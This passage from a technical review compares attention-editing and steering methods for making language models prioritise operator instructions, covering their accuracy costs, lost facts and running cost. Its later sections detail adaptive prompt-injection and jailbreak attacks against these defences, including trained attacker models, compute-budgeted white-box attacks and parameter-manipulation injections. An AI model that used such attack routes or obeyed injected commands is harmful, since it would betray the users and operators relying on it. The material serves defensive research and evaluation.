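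A likely reason is that SpotLight makes its largest changes in heads that barely attend to the instruction. With a target of 0.4, it raises an attention share of 0.1% to 29%, while InstABoost at 19 raises it to only 2%. Relevance may therefore suffer most when an edit overrides heads that were doing something else, though Guardieiro and colleagues didn't test this head by head. A target of 0.4 is also above the range they tuned SpotLight over, so the collapse shows the risk of high settings more than what happens in ordinary use.

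Neither score measures factual accuracy. The relevance prompt told Gemini to ignore correctness and give full marks to an answer "even if the answer is wrong". It also told Gemini to give 0 to a reply such as "I cannot answer that", so a proper refusal would count as irrelevant. If a safety rule is meant to make the model refuse, a falling relevance score could mean that the edit was working.

### Right format, wrong answer

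A better test of over-focus scores obeying the instruction and doing the task separately. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve school mathematics problems and present the answers in a required format. The table shows the percentage of answers with the right format and the percentage with the right result. DIRECTER is their own method.

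| Method | Right format | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, hundredfold boost | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, tenfold boost | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 99.1 | 86.9 |

With SpotLight's target at 0.3, nearly every answer had the right format, but most were wrong. Lowering the target to 0.1, which Kang and Kim found through their own search, kept most of the gain in format and reduced the loss in correct results from 44.7 points to 4.0. PASTA still lost 20 points at the gentler setting. Kang and Kim did not include InstABoost, so their results offer no comparison for its good relevance scores.

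Worked examples in the prompt did as well as the best edit on this test, but they lowered the model's score by 8 to 11 points on two of three tasks with long inputs.

V-Steer scales cached value vectors and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Zeng and colleagues measured its effect on general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Exam questions contain no conflicting rule to suppress, so the researchers boosted the whole system message and suppressed the whole user message, including the question. They measured compliance separately, as the share of conflict tests in which Llama-3.1-8B followed the operator.

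| Edit | MMLU | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 6.8 |
| Operator's text boosted only | 64.2 | 42.5 |
| Boosted, user's values cut by 25% | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| Boosted, user's values cut by 75% | 57.6 | 82.9 |

The default setting, in the last row, lowered scores by 8.5 points on MMLU but by only about 2 points each on IFEval and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Most of the compliance was achievable with a drop of 1.9 points on MMLU. The gates in Heads of Security lowered scores on a harder version of MMLU by at most 1.5 points when all the text was trusted.

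Some of the damage was not visible in average scores. When the operator and user agreed, so that V-Steer had nothing to correct, Llama's average score on a benchmark of instruction priorities fell by only 2.0 points, but its scores on the two safety tests fell by 8.6 and 7.5. At extreme strengths, safety scores could rise because the output degenerated, since a program that checks only whether the model obeyed an attacker counts a garbled reply as a success.

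Editing every head instead of a selected group raised compliance by at most 1.4 points and made repetitive, broken output about 14 times as common. The rate of such output was still only 0.29%, which might be tolerable in a chatbot but would matter to an operator handling millions of requests.

Instructions can also lower accuracy without any edit. *Memory Inception* (2026) tested another way of steering Qwen3-30B-A3B through its cache. A plain prompt asking for a curt manner reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 97.0% to 91.0%. A prompt for an anxious manner reduced accuracy on MMLU from 76.8% to 70.6%. The steering method lost at most 3.0 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MMLU. A fair estimate of how much an edit lowers accuracy therefore compares the edited model with the unedited model, both with the same instruction in its prompt and without it.

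### Facts lost along with an old rule

Exams such as MMLU don't measure whether an edited model retains what the user told it. One developer tested this for V-Steer, an edit related to attention editing, on ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and published the results as an interactive page, *Turn the knob. Watch the fact go*. The developer also wrote the test conversations.

In each conversation, older user messages contained an outdated rule and a fact, such as a flight time or an order number. The current system prompt contained a conflicting rule. The developer boosted the values of the system prompt and reduced those of everything older than the prompt's last change. A fact counted as lost if the correct word was no longer the model's top prediction at the point in the answer where it belonged.

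| Cut in older messages' values | Current rule wins, no boost | Current rule wins, fourfold boost | Facts lost, fourfold boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 63% | 4% |
| 75% | 58% | 68% | 29% |
| 95% | 61% | 69% | 77% |

Going from the weakest cut to the strongest made the model follow the current rule in another 6% of conflicts, but lost another 73% of the facts. The 75% row matches Zeng and colleagues' default suppression. The model replaced missing words with its next-best guesses, which were often plausible, so a user could easily mistake an invented order number for a real one.

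A further experiment showed that the models had lost the facts because the facts were in the suppressed stretch of text. The developer left the words and their order unchanged but marked the message containing the fact as new, so that the cut no longer covered it. At the strongest setting, recall rose from 11% to 100% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0% to 94% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

V-Steer is supposed to limit such damage by editing only heads in which the lower-priority text outweighs the higher-priority text. In this test, that criterion selected 96% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads. Swapping the two texts barely changed the percentage, so the criterion hardly distinguished between them. With a stricter threshold, the model kept every fact but followed the old rule in 32 of 36 conflicts.

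The main tests in the preprint by Zeng and colleagues were narrower, suppressing only the conflicting constraint, typically 5 to 20 tokens. The developer suppressed whole messages because a deployed application can seldom identify which sentence is out of date. In the preprint's results on tasks such as extracting or classifying text, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.1 unedited. Suppressing only the constraint raised the score to 45.5, but suppressing the entire user message reduced it to 15.4, well below the unedited score.

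Boosting alone raised compliance from 6.8% to 42.5% in Zeng and colleagues' test but had no effect in the developer's. The two tests used different conflicts, and nobody has tested which difference between them explains the results.

Suppressing text by editing attention probably causes similar losses, since either method weakens everything in the suppressed text. Boosting was nearly harmless, but boosting attention may not be, because it also reduces what the other tokens contribute.

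### Edits that change strength as the model writes

A fixed strength may be too weak for one word and too strong for the next. Kang and Kim's DIRECTER checks each edit against the unedited model before using it. It multiplies the cached keys of the instruction by 100 in every layer, which changes the attention weights, and finds the word the edited model would choose. It accepts the edit only if

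p(edited model's first choice) ≥ β · p(unedited model's first choice)

Both probabilities come from the unedited model, and β is 0.5. If the unedited model gives its first choice a probability of 0.6, the edit can substitute only a word that already had at least 0.3. When the edit fails the check, DIRECTER drops the least influential half of the layers and tries again, until an edit passes or no layers remain.

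DIRECTER's check prevented the loss of correct results in the mathematics test. On IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, it raised average accuracy from 77.5% to 81.8%, while editing a large fixed set of layers sharply reduced accuracy. Adding the same check to PASTA and SpotLight also reduced their over-focus. GPT-4o-mini judged that 91.7% of DIRECTER's answers succeeded at the main task, compared with 84.8% for the plain prompt and 81.1% for PASTA at its gentler setting.

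Some of the improvement may not come from emphasising the instruction. When Kang and Kim applied the edit to random tokens in the prompt, IFEval accuracy was still 79.2% (±1.1 points). They interpret this as evidence that marking the wrong text does no harm, but it also suggests that marking the correct text may account for only about 60% of the gain.

The check has a drawback for safety because it lets the unedited model's predictions override the edit. If that model assigns a very high probability to a word that breaks the operator's rule, the edit can't replace the word, however strict the rule is. DIRECTER is therefore better suited to instructions that a model follows unreliably than to ones it consistently fails to follow.

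Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, provide the best evidence that steering towards chosen text can improve general ability. Their method, ATAR, makes the model alternate between writing a step of a plan and carrying it out. While the model carries out a step, ATAR emphasises the original question and that step. The emphasis grows when the model is unsure:

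strength = base strength / harmonic mean of the word probabilities

A single weak prediction lowers the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary mean. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.63 but the harmonic mean is 0.25. This harmonic mean makes the strength about four times the base, subject to an upper limit.

Zhang, Tian and Zhang compared ATAR with the same planning procedure without steering in two models. Steering improved accuracy on all six reasoning benchmarks for both. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 79.0% to 83.9% and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 78.8% to 88.0%. The smallest gain on any benchmark was 0.1 points.

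But the steering in those experiments used SPA, which is not an attention edit. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) notes that SPA works on the scores for the next word and needs several passes through the model. When Zhang, Tian and Zhang used PASTA instead, on an older Llama model, ATAR beat ordinary step-by-step prompting by 2.0 to 2.8 points on three benchmarks. That comparison had no version with planning and no steering, so the planning may have produced part of the gain, but the result does show that an attention edit need not damage reasoning.

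ATAR's benefit is also easily lost. When only the current step was emphasised, and not the question, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of algebra problems was 40.9%, compared with 55.5% for the full method and 50.8% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. The model had a clear sub-goal but attended too little to the problem it was meant to solve.

### How activation steering disrupts attention

Since activation steering changes the vectors from which a model computes its queries and keys, it can shift attention without anyone intending it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied the simplest case, in which the method adds a fixed vector r to every query in a head. With strength λ, the new logit is

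s′(i, j) = s(i, j) + λ (r · k(j)) / √d

where k(j) is the key of token j. This is a boost whose size B depends on each token's key. Nobody chooses which text gains, so tokens whose keys happen to point along r take attention from the rest.

Luo and colleagues measured the effect of steering on "focus tokens", the smallest set of tokens that holds 80% of a head's attention. In prompts of about 250 tokens, usually fewer than 30 were focus tokens. Stronger steering moved more attention from these to the rest. In one mathematics problem, a model steered to seek power wrote that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

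Their first remedy removed every part of r that changed the relative logits, but this also removed most of the steering effect, because the steering worked by moving attention. They then developed SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), which tries to block only the movement of attention from focus tokens to the other tokens. It finds the main directions in which the two groups' keys differ and removes those directions from r. If r is (3, 1) and the groups' keys differ only in the first number, SKOP uses (0, 1). The steering can still redistribute attention within each group. SKOP applies this correction to the 20% of heads most at risk and leaves r unchanged in the others.

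The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Truthfulness is a combined score for true and informative answers, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Method | Truthfulness | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the gain in truthfulness and recovered most of the lost ability. This is strong evidence that the displaced attention caused much of the damage. SKOP still lost 8.6 points on GSM8K. On a test of finding facts inserted into texts of about 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

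The focus tokens probably include attention sinks in many heads, so some of the harm may come from activating heads that would otherwise have stayed idle. Luo and colleagues didn't test InstABoost or SpotLight. Their measure would suit both because it records whether an edit takes attention from text that a head was relying on, which the average relevance score can't show.

### A broader test of side effects

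Most of these studies measure a few side effects at one or two strengths, so a loss is easy to miss. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope in October, a good example of a more thorough test. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its 15 metrics cover the intended effect, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, resistance to harmful requests, needless refusals, social bias and truthfulness, along with how each method depends on its training data and transfers to other languages.

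SteerScope plots each method's intended effect against its average side effect at every strength, so the comparison doesn't depend on picking a favourable strength. On both models, any activation steering method that had a stronger intended effect than the main prompting baseline also had larger side effects. On the smaller model, for example, the strongest method raised the expression of a requested concept by 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it also lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

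Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved abilities they weren't aimed at, and that reversing the direction of steering removed or reversed these gains. Side effects can therefore be specific to a concept and not just general damage to the model. Rankings also varied by metric, so an operator who cares most about avoiding needless refusals might choose differently from one who cares about mathematics.

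None of the 23 methods edits attention weights, so the result against activation steering can't be used to judge InstABoost or SpotLight. Most of the targets were also everyday concepts rather than safety rules. The two Gemma models are small and date from 2024, and larger models may tolerate steering better or worse. An equivalent test of attention edits would need the same range of strengths and a prompting baseline, plus a check that the model still uses facts in the text that receives less attention.

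### Running cost

An attention edit can also slow a model down if it requires the full table of attention weights, which fast software such as FlashAttention avoids building. Zeng and colleagues measured 24.7 milliseconds per token with such an edit on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10.3 without it and 10.4 with V-Steer. Memory use barely changed.

Longer prompts use more memory because the table has an entry for every pair of tokens. In a test from *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), the average prompt had 4,362 tokens, which gives about 19 million entries for each head. PASTA raised the time per example on Qwen3-8B from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and peak memory from 27.6 to 50.8 gigabytes. A method that changes the attention weights by editing the keys before the attention calculation added only 0.03 seconds.

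DIRECTER also edits keys and can use the fast software, but its extra passes through the model reduce throughput by about 16%. It was still more than twice as fast as SpotLight in Kang and Kim's test.

InstABoost's constant bias is compatible with fast attention software, so Zeng and colleagues go too far in treating the slowdown as unavoidable for attention edits. However, Guardieiro and colleagues' published code uses a research tool to change the attention weights after they are computed, so an operator who wanted the speed would have to implement the edit differently.

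## Whether the fix holds under attack and on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the low attack success rates reported so far were measured on a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker can watch how an agent responds and reword the attack until it works. A defence may do well on a fixed set only because the model learned in training to ignore the kind of text in that set.

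Shilov and colleagues encountered this on InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides commands in the results of an agent's tools. In the format that Meta-SecAlign's developers use, undefended Llama-3.3-70B followed 46 of 100 injections. Adding a reminder of the user's task cut this to 10, but with the reminder still in place, Llama followed 59 when the injections used a second fixed wording.

A low score can also mean the model has stopped working. In the same format, none of the 100 injections succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, but 91 of its outputs were invalid, and InjecAgent counts an invalid output as a failed attack. When Shilov and colleagues used the model's normal tool format, five injections succeeded.

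Many published defences have failed once attackers could adapt to them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) estimates how much tests with fixed attacks understate the risk. Averaged over the defences tested on Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

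### The gates against a trained attacker

For their main adaptive test, Shilov and colleagues trained several language models to write injections, each against a different target. They ran every attacker against every version of the two models, using 100 InjecAgent goals that the attackers had not seen in training. An attack counted as a success if the model's first action was to call the attacker's tool. The table gives success rates in percent.

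| Attacker trained against | GPT-OSS-20B: no defence | Meta-SecAlign | Heads of Security | Llama-3.3-70B: no defence | Meta-SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 95 | 27 | 5 | 99 | 4 | 0 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 97 | 85 | 10 | 99 | 82 | 1 |
| Heads of Security | 89 | 46 | 3 | 72 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 87 | 31 | 2 | 76 | 0 | 0 |

The highest attack success rates on GPT-OSS-20B were 97% with no defence, 85% with Meta-SecAlign and 10% with the gates. On Llama they were 99%, 82% and 1%. The attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, succeeded 36% of the time, so Luna did worse than the gated GPT-OSS-20B.

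Oddly, the attacker trained against the gates was worse at beating them than the one trained against Meta-SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues suggest that it had too little to learn from. Such an attacker improves by repeating what worked, but only 3.2% of its training attacks on the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded, compared with 80.2% on Meta-SecAlign. On the gated Llama, none succeeded. The 1% on Llama therefore comes from attacks developed on another version of the model, and a person or a better training method might find a weakness this one missed.

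Results at low reasoning effort support this explanation. The figures in the table are for GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. When an attacker was trained against the gated model at low effort, 40% of its training attacks succeeded, and it then succeeded 36% of the time when tested against the gates at that setting. The attacker trained at medium effort succeeded only 8% of the time in the same test. The low-effort attacker had richer feedback, but it had also practised on the exact setting used in the test. Still, the 10% figure is probably low partly because the attacker was poorly trained. The gates kept a large advantage at low effort, where the best attacks succeeded 82% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and every time against the undefended model.

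Even a 10% attack success rate can be too high for an agent that can be attacked repeatedly. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88%. With a 1% chance per attempt, it would be 18%. Real attempts are not independent, so these numbers are only a guide.

### Attackers with full access

Anyone can download GPT-OSS-20B, and Shilov and colleagues have published their gates, so an attacker can study the defended model offline. To test this threat, they had an AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, develop an attack against the gates, then ran it on all three versions of GPT-OSS-20B with a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per case. For AgentDojo, they chose 100 cases in which a fixed attack had failed against every version.

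The attack took 2.6 to 2.7 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on AgentDojo with the gates as with Meta-SecAlign or no defence, and 3.2 to 3.6 times as much on InjecAgent. With the full budget on InjecAgent, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases with the gates, compared with 95% with no defence and 100% with Meta-SecAlign.

So the gates tripled the computation an attack needs but didn't prevent it. An attacker can make up the difference with more hardware or more time. The computation has to be repeated for each case, because each one needs a new text. That could discourage someone who wants to attack thousands of low-value targets, but it would hardly matter to someone after one valuable account.

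The same experiment shows how much the results depend on the choice of attack. An existing attack, not adapted to the gates, succeeded in only 2% of the InjecAgent cases with the gates and 31% without them. That result alone would have made the gates look almost unbreakable. The later rise came partly from the attack being stronger in general, since success against the undefended model also rose, to three times its earlier rate.

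The gates' advantage over Meta-SecAlign also disappeared on Llama. Attacks on a model of that size take so much compute that Shilov and colleagues tested only 20 cases. The attack succeeded in 12 with no defence, 6 with Meta-SecAlign and 7 with the gates. Twenty cases are too few to rank the two defences.

### Scaling heads against jailbreaks

The gates can't help against a jailbreak, in which users themselves try to talk a model into a harmful answer. As *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out, the whole user message is then the attack, so there is no untrusted part to mark. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, take another approach that needs no labels. They multiply the outputs of about 20% of a model's heads by

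α = exp(log 5 · tanh(q · w / √d + b))

where q is the head's query at that token, rescaled to a standard size, d is its length, and w and b are trained. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, α lies between 0.2 and 5. Training chooses the heads and the values of w and b together, and the scaling applies only while the model reads the prompt. Because it scales outputs, AttentionSwitch is not strictly an attention edit, but it is a close relative for which adaptive results exist.

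Letting the scaling factor α depend on the query mattered more than choosing which heads to scale. With 30 training examples, AttentionSwitch rejected 96.6% of harmful prompts on average. Scaling every head lowered this to 92.3%, and giving each selected head a fixed factor lowered it to 82.9%.

Obidov and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on 2,115 harmful prompts covering nine attack types, six of which were absent from training. The unedited models rejected 71.2% of the prompts on average. Five of the six new attack types resemble one used in training, because they also use the model's internals to optimise text. In the sixth, another language model rewrites the request. OpenChat-3.5 with AttentionSwitch rejected 82.1% of those rewritten prompts, compared with 90.6% to 97.5% for the other five new types.

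The researchers also tested for needless refusals with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a goal in football. AttentionSwitch raised the refusal rate from 8.6% to 10.1% with 30 training examples, and to 13.0% with 120.

The adaptive tests used two kinds of attack aimed directly at the defended models. One used the model's internals, and the other used only its replies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model rejected.

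| Model | Attack using internals: no defence | AttentionSwitch | Attack using replies: no defence | AttentionSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6 | 98.3 | 71.5 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 58.3 | 71.5 | 37.9 | 72.3 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 35.3 | 87.7 | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71.9 | 90.2 | 47.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.5 | 97.0 | 57.9 | 89.4 |

On average, the rejection rate rose from 59.2% to 85.2%, so about 15% of the attacks still succeeded. The 85.2% rate is well below the 96.6% in the main test, but adaptation may not explain the whole difference, because the version in the adaptive test was trained only on plain harmful requests and harmless ones. Most of these models are also old and were weakly protected before the fix. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of the attack that used replies fell by only seven percentage points.

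### Comparison with an activation-steering defence

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses activation steering to defend against prompt injection. It finds a direction in a model's internal vectors that makes the model treat text as an instruction, and subtracts that direction from the vectors of every token a tool returns. Against an adaptive attacker on AgentDojo tasks, it cut attack success from 67.3% to 17.5% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. These figures can't be compared with those for the gates, because the attackers and tasks were different.

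CounterSteer's main weakness was parameter manipulation, where the agent uses the right tool but with a value the attacker chose, such as a different account number. An adaptive search found a wording that worked in 13 of 18 cases. Russinovich traced this to the model's reasoning, where it usually quoted the injected sentence and then adopted the value in it. Simple classifiers predicted whether an attack would succeed about as well as chance from the prompt (AUROC 0.45 to 0.53), but they did well at the point where the model wrote the value (0.82 to 0.90).

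The gates could have the same problem, because they treat the model's own reasoning as trusted text. The black-box test of the gates would not have revealed it, because the test counted an attack as successful only when the model called the attacker's tool.

SecAlign's results show why one adaptive test is not enough. A version that Russinovich trained failed in only 1 of the 18 parameter cases, the best result of any defence in that test, whereas Meta-SecAlign failed 85% of the time in Shilov and colleagues' test. The two versions were trained differently, and Russinovich's was trained on the kinds of wording that the search used.

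### Labels, access and architecture

If the software mislabels text, the gates can increase the attention an injected command receives. Suppose a head gives 0.40 of its attention to the user's request, 0.20 to an injected command and 0.40 to the rest of a web page, with gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text. With correct labels, the command's share drops to 0.04. If the software labels the command as trusted, its share rises to 0.31, because the gates still suppress the harmless text around it.

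Such a mistake could easily happen when a user pastes part of a web page into a message. Russinovich notes that CounterSteer leaves this text untouched because it edits only what tools return. The gates could cover pasted text, but only if the software could identify the pasted part.

The operator also has to control the running model. *The Safety Operator* (2026) notes that boosting methods need custom code inside the model's attention layers, which the company serving the model could install but a customer who reaches it over the internet can't. Customers can only add defences outside the model. The only defence that withstood the attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* was of this kind. It used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

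People who run an open model themselves can leave the gates out. Guardieiro and colleagues found that boosting can strengthen a harmful instruction as well as a protective one. Well-meant changes also carry some risk, as *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that even constrained steering can make a model more vulnerable to attack.

Finally, more models now use linear attention, which the gates can't edit. Besides Kimi K3, *SpectralShift* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and MiniMax-01. Gating only the remaining ordinary layers might still help. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such hybrid models the ordinary layers look up information, while the linear layers help build the query for that lookup. Gates on the ordinary layers could limit the lookup, but an injected command might already have influenced the query. CounterSteer doesn't depend on attention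 weights, so in principle it avoids this problem.

### Other languages, long conversations and other models

There is little evidence on how attention edits behave outside English. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested defences other than attention edits on six models in ten languages and found their strength varied with the language and the model. Widely used languages were safer against plain harmful requests but more vulnerable to adversarial ones, so a result in English may be too optimistic or too pessimistic for another language. For injections hidden in documents, *MIPIAD* (2026) describes the multilingual case as underexplored, and its own tests cover only English and Bangla. There is some reason to hope the gates transfer to other languages, because their labels depend on where a text came from and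 not on its language, but their values were learned from mainly English examples.

Instructions also weaken over long conversations, as SpotLight's tests showed. *DIAL* (2026) found that steering every token preserved a requested trait better than a prompt alone. Other steering methods became less effective as conversations went on. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured the share of replies that were fluent and expressed a requested concept. That share fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. With a common steering method, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself.

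The tests of attention edits were much shorter, using five requests for SpotLight and three tasks for the gates. Shilov and colleagues stopped AgentDojo runs at 12,288 tokens and left out a few tasks that could exceed that limit. Length could matter because a gate reduces attention by a fixed ratio. If a head divides its attention equally between trusted and untrusted text, a gate of 0.1 cuts the untrusted share to 9%. If the agent then reads ten times as much untrusted text that attracts attention at the same rate, that share returns to 50% even with the gate. An agent that reads dozens of web pages could lose much of the protection measured on short tasks.

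Each new model needs its own gates. Shilov and colleagues trained a separate set for each of their two models, and the sets look different. The changes are less concentrated in GPT-OSS-20B, where there are fewer layers and half of them attend only to nearby text. The training method might work equally well on other model families, but CounterSteer's results are a reason for caution. It cut adaptive attacks by about three quarters on two models but achieved little on a third, Llama-3.1-8B. That model completes so few tasks that defences are hard to compare on it, which may explain part of the difference. The largest model with published results for the gates, Llama-3.3-70B, is far smaller than Kimi K3.
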